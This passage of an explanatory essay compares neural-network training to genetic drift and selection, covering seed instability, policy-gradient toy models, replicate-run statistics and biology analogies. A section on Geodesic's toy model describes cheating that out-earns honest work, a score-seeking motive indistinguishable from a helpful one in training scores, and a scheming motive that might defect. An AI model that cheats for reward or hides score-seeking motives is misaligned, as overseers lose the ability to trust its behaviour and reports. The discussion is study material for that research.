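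Changing the starting weights by 0.01% of their usual size, or changing just one weight, produced large barriers. The same changes had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training, or 100 updates into a run of 20,000. Halfway through, only changes of about 10% of the starting scale produced any barrier.

A single altered weight can cause a lasting difference because it slightly changes the network's outputs, which changes the next update to all the other weights. When the disturbance came at the very start of training, its direction made little difference. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the instability comes mainly from the network's state early in training rather than from the kind of noise. This would explain why Jordan found that any one source of chance could produce the full variance in test accuracy. Training is only partly comparable to chaos, because the gap between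 two copies of the network did not grow exponentially, as it would in a simple chaotic system.

A barrier can appear between two networks that compute the same thing if their internal units are in a different order. Kwok and colleagues rearranged the units of one network to match the other as closely as possible, but the barriers did not shrink. The networks' internal activity also differed. In the image classifiers trained from scratch, combining the outputs of two copies improved accuracy more when their internal activity was less alike, which suggests that the copies made different mistakes. These results do not show that the copies had learned different rules. Barriers explained only part of the spread in scores among the BERT copies.

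Developers can reduce the early sensitivity by starting with smaller updates or by using wider networks with fewer layers, but even combining these measures did not remove it. Pretrained networks are far more stable, but more pretraining does not always help. BERT models fine-tuned from the end of pretraining had larger barriers on two language tasks than those fine-tuned from earlier points. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo, an open language model, on grade-school math, it was also less stable after longer pretraining.

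### Why an early lead grows

Reinforcement learning can enlarge an accident even when training is otherwise perfectly smooth. The toy model from the research group Geodesic has a handful of possible actions, each with a number θ called a logit. The probability of action i is

pᵢ = e^θᵢ / Σⱼ e^θⱼ,

so raising one logit makes that action more likely and all the others less likely. If action i earns reward rᵢ, the average reward is R̄ = Σ pᵢrᵢ. Training moves each logit in proportion to its effect on that average. A small increase in θᵢ raises pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and lowers every other pⱼ at the rate pᵢpⱼ. Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives

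dθᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − R̄).

The term in brackets is the action's advantage, or how much better it does than average. Two actions with the same reward have the same advantage, but the logit of the more common one moves faster. Since log(p₁/p₂) equals θ₁ − θ₂, the log-ratio of two actions that both earn R changes at the rate

(p₁ − p₂)(R − R̄).

Suppose three actions have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and earn rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.9. The first action's logit rises at 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 per unit of time and the second's at 0.03, while the third's falls at 0.09. The log-ratio of the first two actions' probabilities therefore grows at 0.03. The table shows later values from the same equation, with times rounded.

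| Time | Leader | Runner-up | Failing action | Ratio of leader to runner-up | Growth rate of the log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2.0 | 0.030 |
| 14 | 70% | 26% | 3.4% | 2.7 | 0.015 |
| 75 | 81% | 19% | 0.8% | 4.3 | 0.005 |
| 470 | 90% | 10% | 0.1% | 9.3 | 0.001 |
| 1,800 | 95% | 5% | 0.03% | 18 | 0.0003 |

The runner-up loses most of its share although its reward is never lower than the leader's. The process also slows sharply, because the advantage of the good actions in this example equals the probability of failure, which is shrinking toward zero. A training run of ordinary length could easily end while both actions are still in use.

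*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves two general results about this equation. The probability of every action that earns less than the maximum approaches zero, and among the actions that earn the maximum, the ratio of a more common action's probability to a less common one's always increases. The paper leaves open whether the most common action's probability approaches 1, but it does with three actions like these. The changes in the logits always add up to zero, so as the failing action's logit falls without limit, the sum of the other two must rise without limit. The proof also shows that e^(−θ₂) − e^(−θ₁) stays constant, so θ₂, the less common action's logit, has an upper bound, and θ₁ must rise without limit.

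### Luck in the samples

In these exact equations, chance plays no part once the starting probabilities are set. Actual training cannot use the exact update, because that would require considering every response a model could give. Instead, it samples a group of responses and uses each action's share of the group in place of its probability.

Suppose two good actions each have a probability of 45%, and a group of ten responses contains five of the first, four of the second and one failure. The first logit rises by 5/10 × 0.1 = 0.05 and the second by 0.04, both multiplied by the update step size. The first action is now slightly more likely to appear in the next group, where it would gain again. Larger groups make the initial imbalance smaller. The gap between the two actions' shares of a group has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points with ten responses and 3 with 1,000.

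Geodesic simulated this from an even start. With small groups and large updates, the final splits between the two good actions varied widely across runs. Larger groups and smaller updates kept the runs closer to the exact path, and so closer to an even split.

Luck can also matter for a time even when one action earns more reward. Geodesic considers a model that can honestly complete 80% of its tasks but can cheat successfully on all of them, so honesty earns an average reward of 0.8 and cheating earns 1. Suppose the model starts with honest attempts at 20%, cheating at 5% and failure at 75%. The average reward is 0.21, and the logit for honesty rises at a rate of 0.118, compared with 0.040 for cheating. Once honest attempts reach 94%, with cheating still at 5% and failure at 1%, the average reward is 0.802. Honesty now earns slightly less than average, and cheating begins to gain.

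With exact updates, cheating eventually wins from any starting point. A developer who stopped training early would find an honest model and might conclude that the reward favored honesty, when it actually favored cheating and the starting probabilities had only delayed that outcome. With small groups, some simulated runs found cheating early, even from starting points that were safe under exact updates.

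### How far this resembles genetic drift

In a snail colony with 60 yellow and 30 pink shells and no selection, the expected share of yellow in the next generation is still two-thirds. If drift continues until one color is lost, yellow has a two-thirds chance of taking over and pink has a one-third chance. In the toy model without sampling, by contrast, an action that starts at 60% always wins against one that starts at 30%. With sampling, the second action can win, but the average update still favors the first.

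The early luck therefore resembles drift, but what follows does not. Biologists classify similar cases, in which a variant does better because it is already common, as a form of selection. But this is not directional selection as defined for training, because the winning action does not earn a higher reward, and the other action would win if the two swapped starting probabilities.

Another difference appears once the failing action is gone. If training uses a baseline, meaning it subtracts the average reward before each update, two actions that both earn 1 have an advantage of zero, so updates stop and their probabilities stay fixed. Without a baseline, each update raises the logit of whichever action was sampled. If the actions stand at 60% and 40%, drawing the first raises its logit by 0.4 and lowers the other's by 0.4, while drawing the second moves each logit by 0.6 in the opposite direction.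 The average change in the first action's logit is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. The logits keep moving with no expected direction, which is much closer to neutral drift.

The baseline also affects whether luck can leave an agent stuck on a worse action. Without a baseline, an action that earns 0.5 becomes more likely every time the agent draws it, even if another would earn 1. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) calls this behavior "committal". Among baselines that produce equally noisy updates, the study found that lower ones made agents more committal. For one training method, even the baseline with the least noise could leave an agent stuck on an inferior action. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) measures commitment by how quickly the probability of all other actions would shrink if the agent drew the same action forever.

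Theorists do not agree that the leader must gain. Barzdukas and colleagues note that a different way of scaling the updates, called the natural gradient, gives

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − R̄),

which is the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory. The bracket now multiplies the probability itself, so actions at 60% and 30% with an advantage of 0.1 both grow by 10% per unit of time and stay at a ratio of two to one. An accident of sampling would then shift the ratio without anything to enlarge or reverse it, as in neutral drift.

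GRPO, a common method for training language models, compares each response with the average of its group. According to *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026), GRPO does not itself change the ratios among correct solutions, but they can still drift at random, while under an older method called STaR one solution takes over. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that one solution takes over under GRPO too. In its simulation with three equally correct answers, the ratios kept diverging until one answer had nearly all the probability. The two analyses seem to differ in how they translate an update into a change of probability. A language model's responses share billions of weights, so neither paper's simple equation describes its training exactly.

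*Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes GRPO as a combination of selection and drift. The average update behaves like natural selection, and sampling a finite group adds noise like that in the Wright–Fisher model, the standard model of genetic drift. This noise is weakest when one action is nearly certain, just as genetic drift is weak in a population that is almost all one type. The resemblance to genetic drift is closest while rewards are noisy. If only two actions remain and they always earn the same reward, subtracting the group average cancels their rewards and the noise disappears.

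Other formal work connects training with evolution at the level of the weights. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analyze a procedure that adds small random mutations to all of a network's weights. It keeps every mutation that lowers the loss U, and it keeps one that raises the loss by ΔU with probability e^(−βΔU). If the mutations have standard deviation σ and are very small, the weights x follow

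dx/dt = −(βσ²/2)∇U + random noise.

The first part is ordinary gradient descent, which gradually lowers the loss and is how most networks are trained. Where the loss is flat, that part vanishes and the weights wander at random, which is fairly close to neutral drift. But ordinary training has no such built-in noise. Its randomness comes mostly from the batches and can fade as the network fits every example, so the equivalence does not show that ordinary training drifts. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic) derives a related equivalence for algorithms based on a biological theory of adaptation. Both results support calling gradient descent "selection" more than they support calling it "drift".

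### Motives that earn the same reward

The toy model can also describe motives. Geodesic imagines an AI system with several competing motives, each of which leads to certain actions in training and possibly to different actions elsewhere. A motive's reward is the average reward of the actions it leads to. The earlier equation then applies, with motives in place of actions.

Suppose the leader in the table is a motive to help users, the runner-up is a motive to get high scores, and the failing action is an ineffective motive. If the first two lead to identical actions in training, the helpful motive ends at 95%. If they swap starting positions, the score-seeking motive ends at 95% instead, but the average reward rises along exactly the same curve, so a developer watching the training scores would see no difference. In a situation where score-seeking leads to harm, the first system would usually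 behave well and the second badly.

Whether the motive was due to chance depends on where the starting shares came from. If every run begins reinforcement learning from the same pretrained model, the same motive starts with a 60% to 30% lead each time, which favors it in every run, so the outcome reflects a shared bias. Chance has more influence if the motives start nearly level, if the groups are small, or if different pretraining seeds give different motives the lead.

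The argument also assumes that the motives earn the same reward, and even a small difference can change which one prevails. Geodesic mentions that a scheming motive may sometimes lead a system to defect during training, which would reduce its reward and let a sincere motive overtake it, even one that started much weaker. Under the exact equation, the motive with more reward eventually prevails, however small the difference, though perhaps not before training ends. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that motivations are especially underspecified and that a model's character can change a lot during reinforcement learning. That is a reason to study the mechanism, but neither essay measures motives in a real model.

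### What happens in language models

Barzdukas and colleagues built language models to fit the assumptions. They fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters to answer about half the time as "Alice" and half as "Bob". Alice answered multiple-choice questions correctly when they were labeled A and refused the same questions when they were labeled B, and Bob did the reverse. After reinforcement learning only on questions labeled A, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labeled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labeled B.

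In another version, the model reasoned in English or Chinese instead of giving a name. Fine-tuning had linked Chinese to correct answers on label B, and the reward depended only on the final answer. Training on B raised the share of Chinese reasoning on A from 40% to 95%, and accuracy on A fell from 55% to 11%. Biologists call a similar effect hitchhiking, in which a trait spreads because it is linked to one that selection favors.

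Selection drove both results, since Alice earned more reward than Bob on label A and Chinese reasoning earned more on label B. The results confirm that inferior policies die out but provide little evidence about ties. A third experiment happened to include a tie. Barzdukas and colleagues trained a model to imitate three policies, which answered questions labeled with years up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. The policies supplied 80%, 15% and 5% of the training examples, respectively. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to 2025 questions, on which the second and third policies do equally well. The second policy ended with 81%, so its ratio to the third rose from about 3 to at least 4.3, which is consistent with a growing lead. The evidence is slight, because the true starting ratio may not have been exactly 3 and judging a model by its single most likely answer exaggerates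 small leads.

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small language models from scratch on math solutions in several recognizable formats, some written as code and others in ordinary language. This pretraining gave the models a mixture of formats. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on grade-school math problems, rewarding correct answers. The models settled on a single format, usually within one pass through the problems.

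The most common format at the start did not always become dominant. One model with 150 million parameters began with 62% of its solutions in one code format and 28% in another, called TinyGSM, and ended up using TinyGSM. This can happen in the toy model, because a common action becomes rarer if it is less accurate than average. In most of the runs, the format that was most accurate at the start became dominant, as expected under selection.

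Two exceptions are harder to explain. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the rival code format in pretraining, the rival format became dominant and final accuracy was lower, even though the starting shares were similar and TinyGSM was still more accurate. A 1-billion-parameter model switched to ordinary language, which had been its least common format and not its most accurate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this larger model had more capacity to answer correctly in ordinary language. The toy model leaves this out because it keeps the reward of each action fixed, while in real training one format can improve faster than another. The smaller model's shift to the rival code format could still be an accident of the run.

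The best example of a tie in these experiments is the choice between single and double quotation marks around the notes in a model's code. The choice should not affect correctness. A model trained only on TinyGSM used both kinds at first, then settled on one during reinforcement learning. This is consistent with a growing lead, but only repeated runs could show whether another seed would have settled on the other kind.

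Training settings affect how completely one format takes over. Zhao and colleagues used a penalty that discourages a model from moving far from its starting point. When they made the penalty ten times stronger, the model still wrote some solutions in ordinary language, and its first-attempt accuracy was about the same. This fits the idea that earning the reward did not require the other formats to disappear.

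A pattern may also become more common because it works better. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on two kinds of math problem in proportions of 50–50, 75–25 and 90–10. In all three cases, reinforcement learning brought accuracy close to perfect by matching each problem to the reasoning pattern that suited it best. The pattern suited to the more common problems therefore became more common. Someone who counted only the patterns could have mistaken this for the growth of an early lead.

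A behavior that loses out in training did not necessarily earn less reward, because the model may hardly have tried it. An action with a probability of 1 in 1,000 appears in fewer than 1% of groups of eight samples, so training rarely has a chance to reinforce it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied agents that had to change tools after their usual one failed. The agents kept their old habit below a certain threshold, but above it they discovered the switch and applied it across different rules. A formula fitted to 13 training recipes predicted the results of recipes that lay between them but failed for lower learning rates and new model sizes, so it cannot yet predict the threshold for a large language model.

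## What can repeated runs show about chance and selection?

Reinforcement learning can settle on a behavior because it earned more reward than the alternatives, or because it happened to be more common early in training than others that earned the same reward. The finished network may look the same in both cases. Repeating the run produces a set of outcomes to compare, and biologists and philosophers have worked out much of what we can infer from such comparisons.

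### Polar bears and the law of likelihood

Elliott Sober (2005), in *Is Drift a Serious Alternative to Natural Selection*, asks how to tell whether natural selection explains the length of polar bears' fur. He compares pure drift, in which fur length makes no difference to survival or reproduction, with selection plus drift, in which one length is best and bears do worse the further their fur is from that length. Both hypotheses include chance, so the question is whether selection also acted.

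If many bear populations start with the same fur length and evolve separately by drift alone, fur gets longer in some and shorter in others, so the spread grows while the average across populations stays where it began. If selection also acts, the average moves toward the optimum, and selection limits the spread by moving populations that stray back toward that optimum.

To weigh the hypotheses against an observation, Sober uses a rule called the law of likelihood. An observation O favors hypothesis H₁ over H₂ if O is more probable under H₁, and the strength of the evidence is the ratio

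P(O | H₁) / P(O | H₂).

This ratio is not the probability that H₁ is true, which also depends on how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand.

Sober distinguishes four cases, in which the bears may now be at the optimum, past it, partway to it, or further from it than their ancestors were. The table illustrates these cases with invented numbers. The ancestral fur length is 6 cm and the optimum is 12 cm. Pure drift predicts a bell curve centered on 6 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm. Selection plus drift predicts one with a standard deviation of 2 cm, centered on 10 cm because the bears have not had time to reach the optimum.

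| Fur length now | Position | Hypothesis favored | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 cm | At the optimum | Selection plus drift | 6.7 |
| 13 cm | Past the optimum | Selection plus drift | 7.4 |
| 10 cm | Short of the optimum | Selection plus drift | 3.6 |
| 7 cm | Far short of the optimum | Pure drift | 1.9 |
| 5 cm | Further away than the ancestors | Pure drift | 14 |

If the bears fall short of the optimum, whether the evidence favors selection or drift depends on how far they have moved, how long they have been evolving and how strong the selection would have been. In this example, bears that had gone far past the optimum, to 20 cm, would be evidence for drift, because drift's curve is wider.

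The test requires evidence about the ancestors and the optimum that does not come from the present bears. Measuring 10 cm of fur and then declaring 10 cm the optimum biases the comparison toward selection. An adaptive explanation invented after seeing a network's goal has the same weakness. Developers can get independent evidence more easily than biologists, since they can save the starting network, measure its behavior and often calculate how much reward each behavior would have earned.

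### How much one run can tell

Suppose selection would give a network some trait in 95% of runs and chance would do so in 50%. A developer trains one network, and it has the trait. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, so someone who had considered the two explanations equally plausible should now put selection at about 66%. If the rival explanation is instead a shared bias that produces the trait in 90% of runs, the ratio is only 1.06, and the run is almost no evidence for selection over the bias.

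One run is much more informative about traits that chance would rarely produce. If only one network in 100 would have the trait without selection, the ratio is 95. Skill at chess is an extreme example, because a network with random weights practically never plays well. A single run of AlphaZero is therefore enough to show that training selected for winning. AlphaZero's preference for one reply to the Ruy Lopez over another is much closer to the coin flip. So one trained network can be good evidence of how training affected its abilities but poor evidence of why it has one of several equally rewarded goals.

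If the runs are independent, their ratios multiply. Three runs that all have the trait give a ratio of 1.9³, or about 6.9, and five give about 25. A run without the trait counts heavily against selection, because the chance of that result is 5% under selection and 50% under the coin flip. Four runs with the trait and one without give a ratio of 1.3.

Runs that start from the same pretrained model are not fully independent. An accident in pretraining could give all of them the trait, just as Chang and colleagues' models inherited most of their pattern of refusals from pretraining. Fine-tuning one pretrained model ten times therefore gives ten samples of fine-tuning but only one of pretraining.

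### Why agreement does not prove selection

Even if all ten runs of a training recipe produce the same trait, training may not have favored it. The table shows the probability of three possible results if each run has a fixed chance of producing the trait.

| Runs with the trait | Coin flip (50%) | Shared bias (90%) | Selection (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
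| 5 of 10 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.00006 |

Seeing the trait in all ten runs practically rules out the coin flip, but it favors selection over shared bias by a factor of only 1.7. If one of the ten runs lacks the trait, the evidence slightly favors bias. Seeing it in all of 100 runs would favor selection by more than 200 to 1, but only because the example assigns selection a rate of 95% and bias a rate of 90%. More runs only improve the estimate of how often the trait appears, so if bias also produced it in 95% of runs, no number of runs could distinguish the two explanations.

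The sorting networks are a real example of this, since the scale of the starting weights alone could make all 100 seeds use both layers. Someone who saw only those runs could easily have concluded that using both layers helps a network sort.

To separate selection from bias, a developer has to change one without affecting the other. To test whether the warehouse robots steer by the wall because the lamp sometimes failed in training, the developer could repair the lamp and train another set. If the new robots head for the wall just as often, the lamp failures were not the cause. If they do so much less often, the failures probably were the cause.

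The spread across seeds in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* can show whether a new recipe differs from the old one, but it can't serve as a null for selection, because all the repeated runs used the original training objective. A null for selection requires runs in which the trait didn't affect the reward.

### Why disagreement does not disprove selection

If ten runs split five and five, the table's last row gives strong evidence against selection for that trait over its rival, but selection may still have been strong. The geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolution as movement over a landscape with several "adaptive peaks", each a combination of traits that is fitter than anything close to it. Populations under the same selection can climb different peaks if chance has put them on different slopes. If two peaks are equally high and populations are equally likely to start on the slopes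 of either, the expected split is five and five, the same as for a coin flip.

Hanabi has many such peaks. An agent that abandoned its pair's convention would confuse its partner and lose points, so selection explains why a convention lasts, even when chance determined which one the pair learned.

Runs that fall into two clusters could reflect selection or chance, because drift alone can produce clusters. Once a snail colony has lost every yellow shell, only mutation or migration can bring yellow back, so drifting colonies tend to end up with either no yellow shells or only yellow ones.

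A more useful test is to push a finished network slightly away from its usual behavior and resume training. If selection produced the behavior, training should return the network to the nearest reward peak, but if the behavior was neutral, nothing in the reward would restore it. The push must be small, since a large one could move the network onto the slope of another peak.

Runs can also disagree because selection has not finished. If a developer stopped several runs of Geodesic's cheating example at the same step, some might have begun to cheat while others had not. The disagreement would disappear with more training.

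### Adaptation, chance and history in bacteria

Repeating a run from scratch mixes the effects of the starting point with those of what happens afterwards. Travisano, Mongold and colleagues (1995), in *Experimental tests of the roles of adaptation, chance, and history in evolution*, designed an experiment that separates them. They began with 12 populations of *E. coli* that had descended from one strain and lived on glucose for 2,000 generations. They took one bacterium from each population and used its descendants to found three new populations, then grew all 36 on a different sugar, maltose, for another 1,000 generations.

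The three populations in each trio started out genetically identical, so any differences between them at the end came from chance, such as which mutations happened to arise. Lasting differences between trios came from history, meaning whatever their ancestors had acquired on glucose. Travisano and colleagues treated a change in the average of all 36 populations as adaptation.

The founders differed considerably in how well they grew on maltose, because evolving on glucose had not selected for that ability. After 1,000 generations, the populations had reached similar fitness despite their different histories and the chance events along the way. Cell size, which was only weakly correlated with fitness, depended more on history and chance. The same contrast appeared in a second experiment, in which the bacteria faced a new temperature instead of a new sugar.

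The same calculation works for training runs. Suppose a developer pretrains three robot controllers with different seeds and then puts each through reinforcement learning three times, producing three groups of three. Before reinforcement learning, the robots head for the wall in 20% of test warehouses on average. Afterwards, the three groups average 30%, 50% and 70%, with a standard deviation of 15 points within each group.

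The average change is +30 points. The variance due to chance after pretraining is 15², or 225. The variance between the group averages is 400, but this overstates the effect of history, because each average covers only three robots and so contains some luck of its own. If V is the variance between group averages, s² the variance within groups and n the number of runs in each group, the variance due to history is

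V − s²/n = 400 − 225/3 = 325,

which gives a standard deviation of 18 points. In this example, history and later chance matter about equally, and both are smaller than the average change.

| Part | In the bacteria | In training runs | What else it may contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Change in the average of all populations | Change in the average of all runs during a training stage | Shared bias |
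| History | Differences between trios | Differences between groups that began from different models | Earlier chance, or earlier selection on different data |
| Chance | Differences within a trio | Differences between runs from one model | Chance that decided between peaks |

Calling the average change in reward "adaptation" is reasonable, since reinforcement learning is meant to raise reward. An average change in any other behavior could come from a shared bias or be a side effect of selection for something else. In Barzdukas and colleagues' experiments, for example, refusals spread because they were linked to correct answers on other questions.

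Differences between starting models may have nothing to do with chance if the models were pretrained on different data. Chang and colleagues note that separating the effect of a pretraining run from that of its data recipe requires two runs of the same recipe with the same post-training. Yang and Park's small networks met this condition. They had all seen the same pretraining data, so the large differences that persisted through repeated fine-tuning were due to chance in pretraining.

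These figures divide up the variation among many runs, not the causes of one network's behavior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a comparison that Sober made in 1984. If a fair coin lands heads six times in ten, it makes no sense to ask how much of the result came from the coin's fairness and how much from the number of tosses. Similarly, no calculation can show that one robot's wall habit came 60% from selection and 40% from chance.

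### Convergence in what training measures

Later experiments have complicated the result for fitness. Smith, Smith and colleagues found in *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* that both distant ancestry and recent adaptation affected how fit bacterial populations became, but only recent adaptation had predictable effects. Populations therefore often converge on the trait under selection, but not always.

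How much convergence researchers find also depends on how finely they describe the outcome. The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if the "tape" of life were replayed, the result would be very different each time. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, reviewed laboratory experiments that replay evolution on a small scale. Outcomes were often repeatable when defined broadly. For example, replicate populations often had mutations in the same genes, but not the same mutations. As lineages accumulated more differences, selection became less able to make them converge. Like the replicate populations, the BERT copies had something broad in common, a shortcut, but departed from it in different ways.

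Travisano and colleagues started with bacteria from the Long-Term Evolution Experiment, which Richard Lenski began in 1988. According to the project's website, The LTEE, the fitness of the replicate populations has followed very similar paths, which may not be surprising, since fitness combines the effects of all the underlying changes. Two populations can reach the same fitness through different mutations.

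Loss, like fitness, is a total to which many traits contribute. *Straight to Zero* (2025) trained language models with 111 million parameters five times at each of many settings and found remarkably little variation in final loss. The only exception was training at the highest learning rate (the size of each update) without ever reducing it, where the loss sometimes jumped and did not fully recover. Five nearly identical losses mean that the runs became about equally good at predicting text. The runs are most likely to differ in traits that contribute little to the loss, as cell size contributed little to fitness.

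### Population size as a sign of drift

Variation across replicates is better evidence of drift if it depends on population size. Lamotte's small snail colonies had 500 to 1,000 members, and the large ones had 3,000 to 10,000. The small colonies differed more from one another in color, and seven of them had only one form of snail, compared with two of the large ones. Drift also predicts this loss of forms, because random fluctuations are more likely to eliminate a form in a small colony.

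According to Millstein, Lamotte compared many colonies at one time because following one through the generations would have been impractical. A generation of these snails takes at least two years, and a changing environment could produce the same fluctuations as drift. More generally, if one cause leaves a pattern that the other known causes would not, finding that pattern is evidence that this cause contributed. This evidence does not show that the other causes were absent, and variation remained substantial among Lamotte's large colonies too.

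The argument that a change is too large to be drift fails without good figures for population size. In 1947, Ronald Fisher and E. B. Ford studied the scarlet tiger moth and reported that the share of one gene fluctuated too much from year to year for drift to explain. The fluctuations were also no larger in small populations than in large ones, so Fisher and Ford concluded that selection was responsible. Wright replied that evidence against drift is not evidence for selection, since migration could have had the same effect. Fisher and Ford also had no population counts for the years with the significant changes, when the populations might have shrunk.

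In an experiment published in 1957, Theodosius Dobzhansky and Olga Pavlovsky founded ten populations of fruit flies with 4,000 flies each and ten with 20 each, all from a stock in which two versions of a chromosome were equally common. After about a year and a half, the share of one version had fallen to between 20% and 35% in the populations with 4,000 founders, and to between 16% and 47% in those with 20. The fall in every population suggests selection, and the wider range among those with fewer founders suggests drift. This is close to what Sober's model predicts for selection plus drift.

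Philosophers disagree about what Dobzhansky and Pavlovsky manipulated. Kenneth Reisman and Patrick Forber cite the experiment as proof that drift is a cause, since reducing the number of founders made the outcomes more variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the experiment may have manipulated only population size, which affects drift but is not the process itself. A more direct intervention would change how the sampling works, for example by making it depend on the flies' traits.

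### Batch size as the counterpart in training

In ordinary training, the closest analogue of population size is batch size, the number of examples used to compute each update. Each batch gives an estimate of the update that the whole dataset would give. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025), which compares learning with natural selection, explains that the variance of the error in this estimate is inversely proportional to batch size, so four times as many examples halve its standard deviation. If training resembled drift, networks trained with small batches should differ more from one another than networks trained with large ones.

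*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) trained a language model with 50 million parameters using five seeds at each of several settings. At the best setting, which used a batch size of 64, the final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0027 across seeds. With smaller batches or higher learning rates, the variation was up to three times as large.

*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) derives a similar rule for a network's Lipschitz constant K, which limits how much the output can change when the input changes slightly. For large batches of size M, the variance of K is approximately

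Var(K) ≈ (average of K)² × C/M,

where C depends on the training so far but not on M. With batches of 32 to 384 examples, the variance closely followed this rule. But the calculation used statistics collected during training, which is less direct than comparing the behavior of many finished networks.

Other results show the opposite. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on three separate samples of text at each batch size. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0002 with batches of 32 and 0.0032 with batches of 256, about 15 times as large. The runs with larger batches also used a learning rate four times as high and made fewer passes through the data. In a common approximation, training noise depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size. That ratio was half as large in the runs with larger batches, so the higher learning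 rate alone does not obviously explain the result. The three samples also contained different text, and three runs at each setting give only a very rough estimate of the standard deviation.

Chance also enters training through sources other than batches. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five copies of a model with 300 million parameters in each of three ways. The loss had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights did and 0.0072 when only the data order did. With the data order fixed, every copy received the same batches and therefore the same sampling noise, yet the copies differed almost as much as when both factors varied. Larger batches cannot remove variation that begins with the starting weights. Drift in a snail colony is different because each generation adds change in proportion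 to its sampling noise, whereas noise in training triggers a divergence that soon continues without it.

Training set size is another possible counterpart, since a small dataset is a small sample of the available examples. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared language tasks with training sets of different sizes and found a weak correlation (−0.25) between size and variance across seeds. Two tasks with fairly large datasets still had high variance. The tasks also differed in difficulty and label quality, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

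Batch size is therefore a much weaker sign of drift in neural networks than population size is in snails. It can also affect which solutions training favors, because noisy updates help a network escape poor solutions where exact updates would leave it stuck. Most of these studies measured the loss, where selection makes runs most alike.

In reinforcement learning, a closer parallel is the number of responses the model samples for each update. Suppose one behavior succeeds 91% of the time and another 90%. With eight samples of each, the difference between their observed success rates has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, so almost half of the updates in which those rates differ will favor the worse behavior. With 8,000 samples of each, the standard deviation is about half a point. A small advantage can still have an effect over many small updates, but it may have little in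 short runs with few samples per update.

A developer could use repeated runs to test whether training favored either of two behaviors. Every run would start with the behaviors equally common and use the same number and size of updates. The developer would try several group sizes, with many seeds for each. If neither reward nor a shared bias favored either behavior, the average final share would stay near half, and smaller groups would produce a wider spread around it. If one behavior earned more reward, the average would move toward it, and the shift would be easiest to see with the largest groups.

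## Should chance be presumed until selection is shown?

When nobody can repeat a training run, the explanation we accept for a network's behavior may depend on who has the burden of proof. Biologists have the same problem because they can rarely rerun evolution.

### Adaptive stories that nothing could refute

In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) complained that their colleagues accepted adaptive stories just because they sounded plausible. When evidence went against one story, they argued, biologists replaced it with another without asking whether the trait was an adaptation at all.

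One of Gould and Lewontin's examples was an experiment by David Barash, who put a stuffed male bluebird near two nests while the resident males were away. He did this once before the females laid eggs and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked the model and their own mates the first time, but were much calmer later. Barash explained that males guard against rivals most fiercely before laying, when another male could still father the chicks. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might simply have recognized the model. Barash could have checked by showing some males the model for the first time after laying. When other researchers tried a similar experiment on a related species, the males never attacked their mates. The researchers suggested that replacement mates were scarcer in that species, and counted both results as consistent with evolutionary theory.

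Explanations of learned goals can be hard to refute for the same reason. If the warehouse robot's lamp never failed in training, someone can propose instead that the wall route was slightly faster. Even a test can mislead. Suppose each training run has a 50% chance of producing the wall habit, whether or not the lamp works. If the developer blames a faulty lamp, repairs it and trains a new robot, the habit will disappear half the time, and the developer will wrongly credit the repair.

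This is a good reason to demand tests, but not to presume chance. Gould and Lewontin themselves regarded selection as the most important mechanism of evolution. They listed five kinds of alternative to the usual adaptive story, and drift is only one of them. The table pairs each with a possible counterpart in training.

| Alternative | Example | Possible counterpart in training |
|---|---|---|
| No selection on the trait | A gene variant takes over a small population by drift | A model settles on single quotation marks instead of double ones |
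| Side effect of selection for something else | Some insects keep juvenile features because selection favored early breeding | Refusals spread because they accompany correct answers to other questions |
| Good fit without selection | The current around a coral shapes its growth | A model adjusts to a user's style within one conversation |
| Several good solutions | Snails on different islands build thick white shells in different ways | Hanabi agents settle on different conventions |
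| New use for something already present | Artists decorate the gaps between a church's arches | Reinforcement learning makes use of a habit from pretraining |

Snails of the genus *Cerion* almost always have white, thick, squat shells on windy, rocky coasts, which Gould and Lewontin accept as an adaptation. But there are at least two ways for the shell to become white, two to become thick and three to become squat, and all 12 combinations occur in the Bahamas. Gould and Lewontin doubted there was any point in asking why one island's combination was better than another's. Selection explains why the shells are thick and white, but the combination on each island depends on history.

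### From a neutral theory to a neutral null

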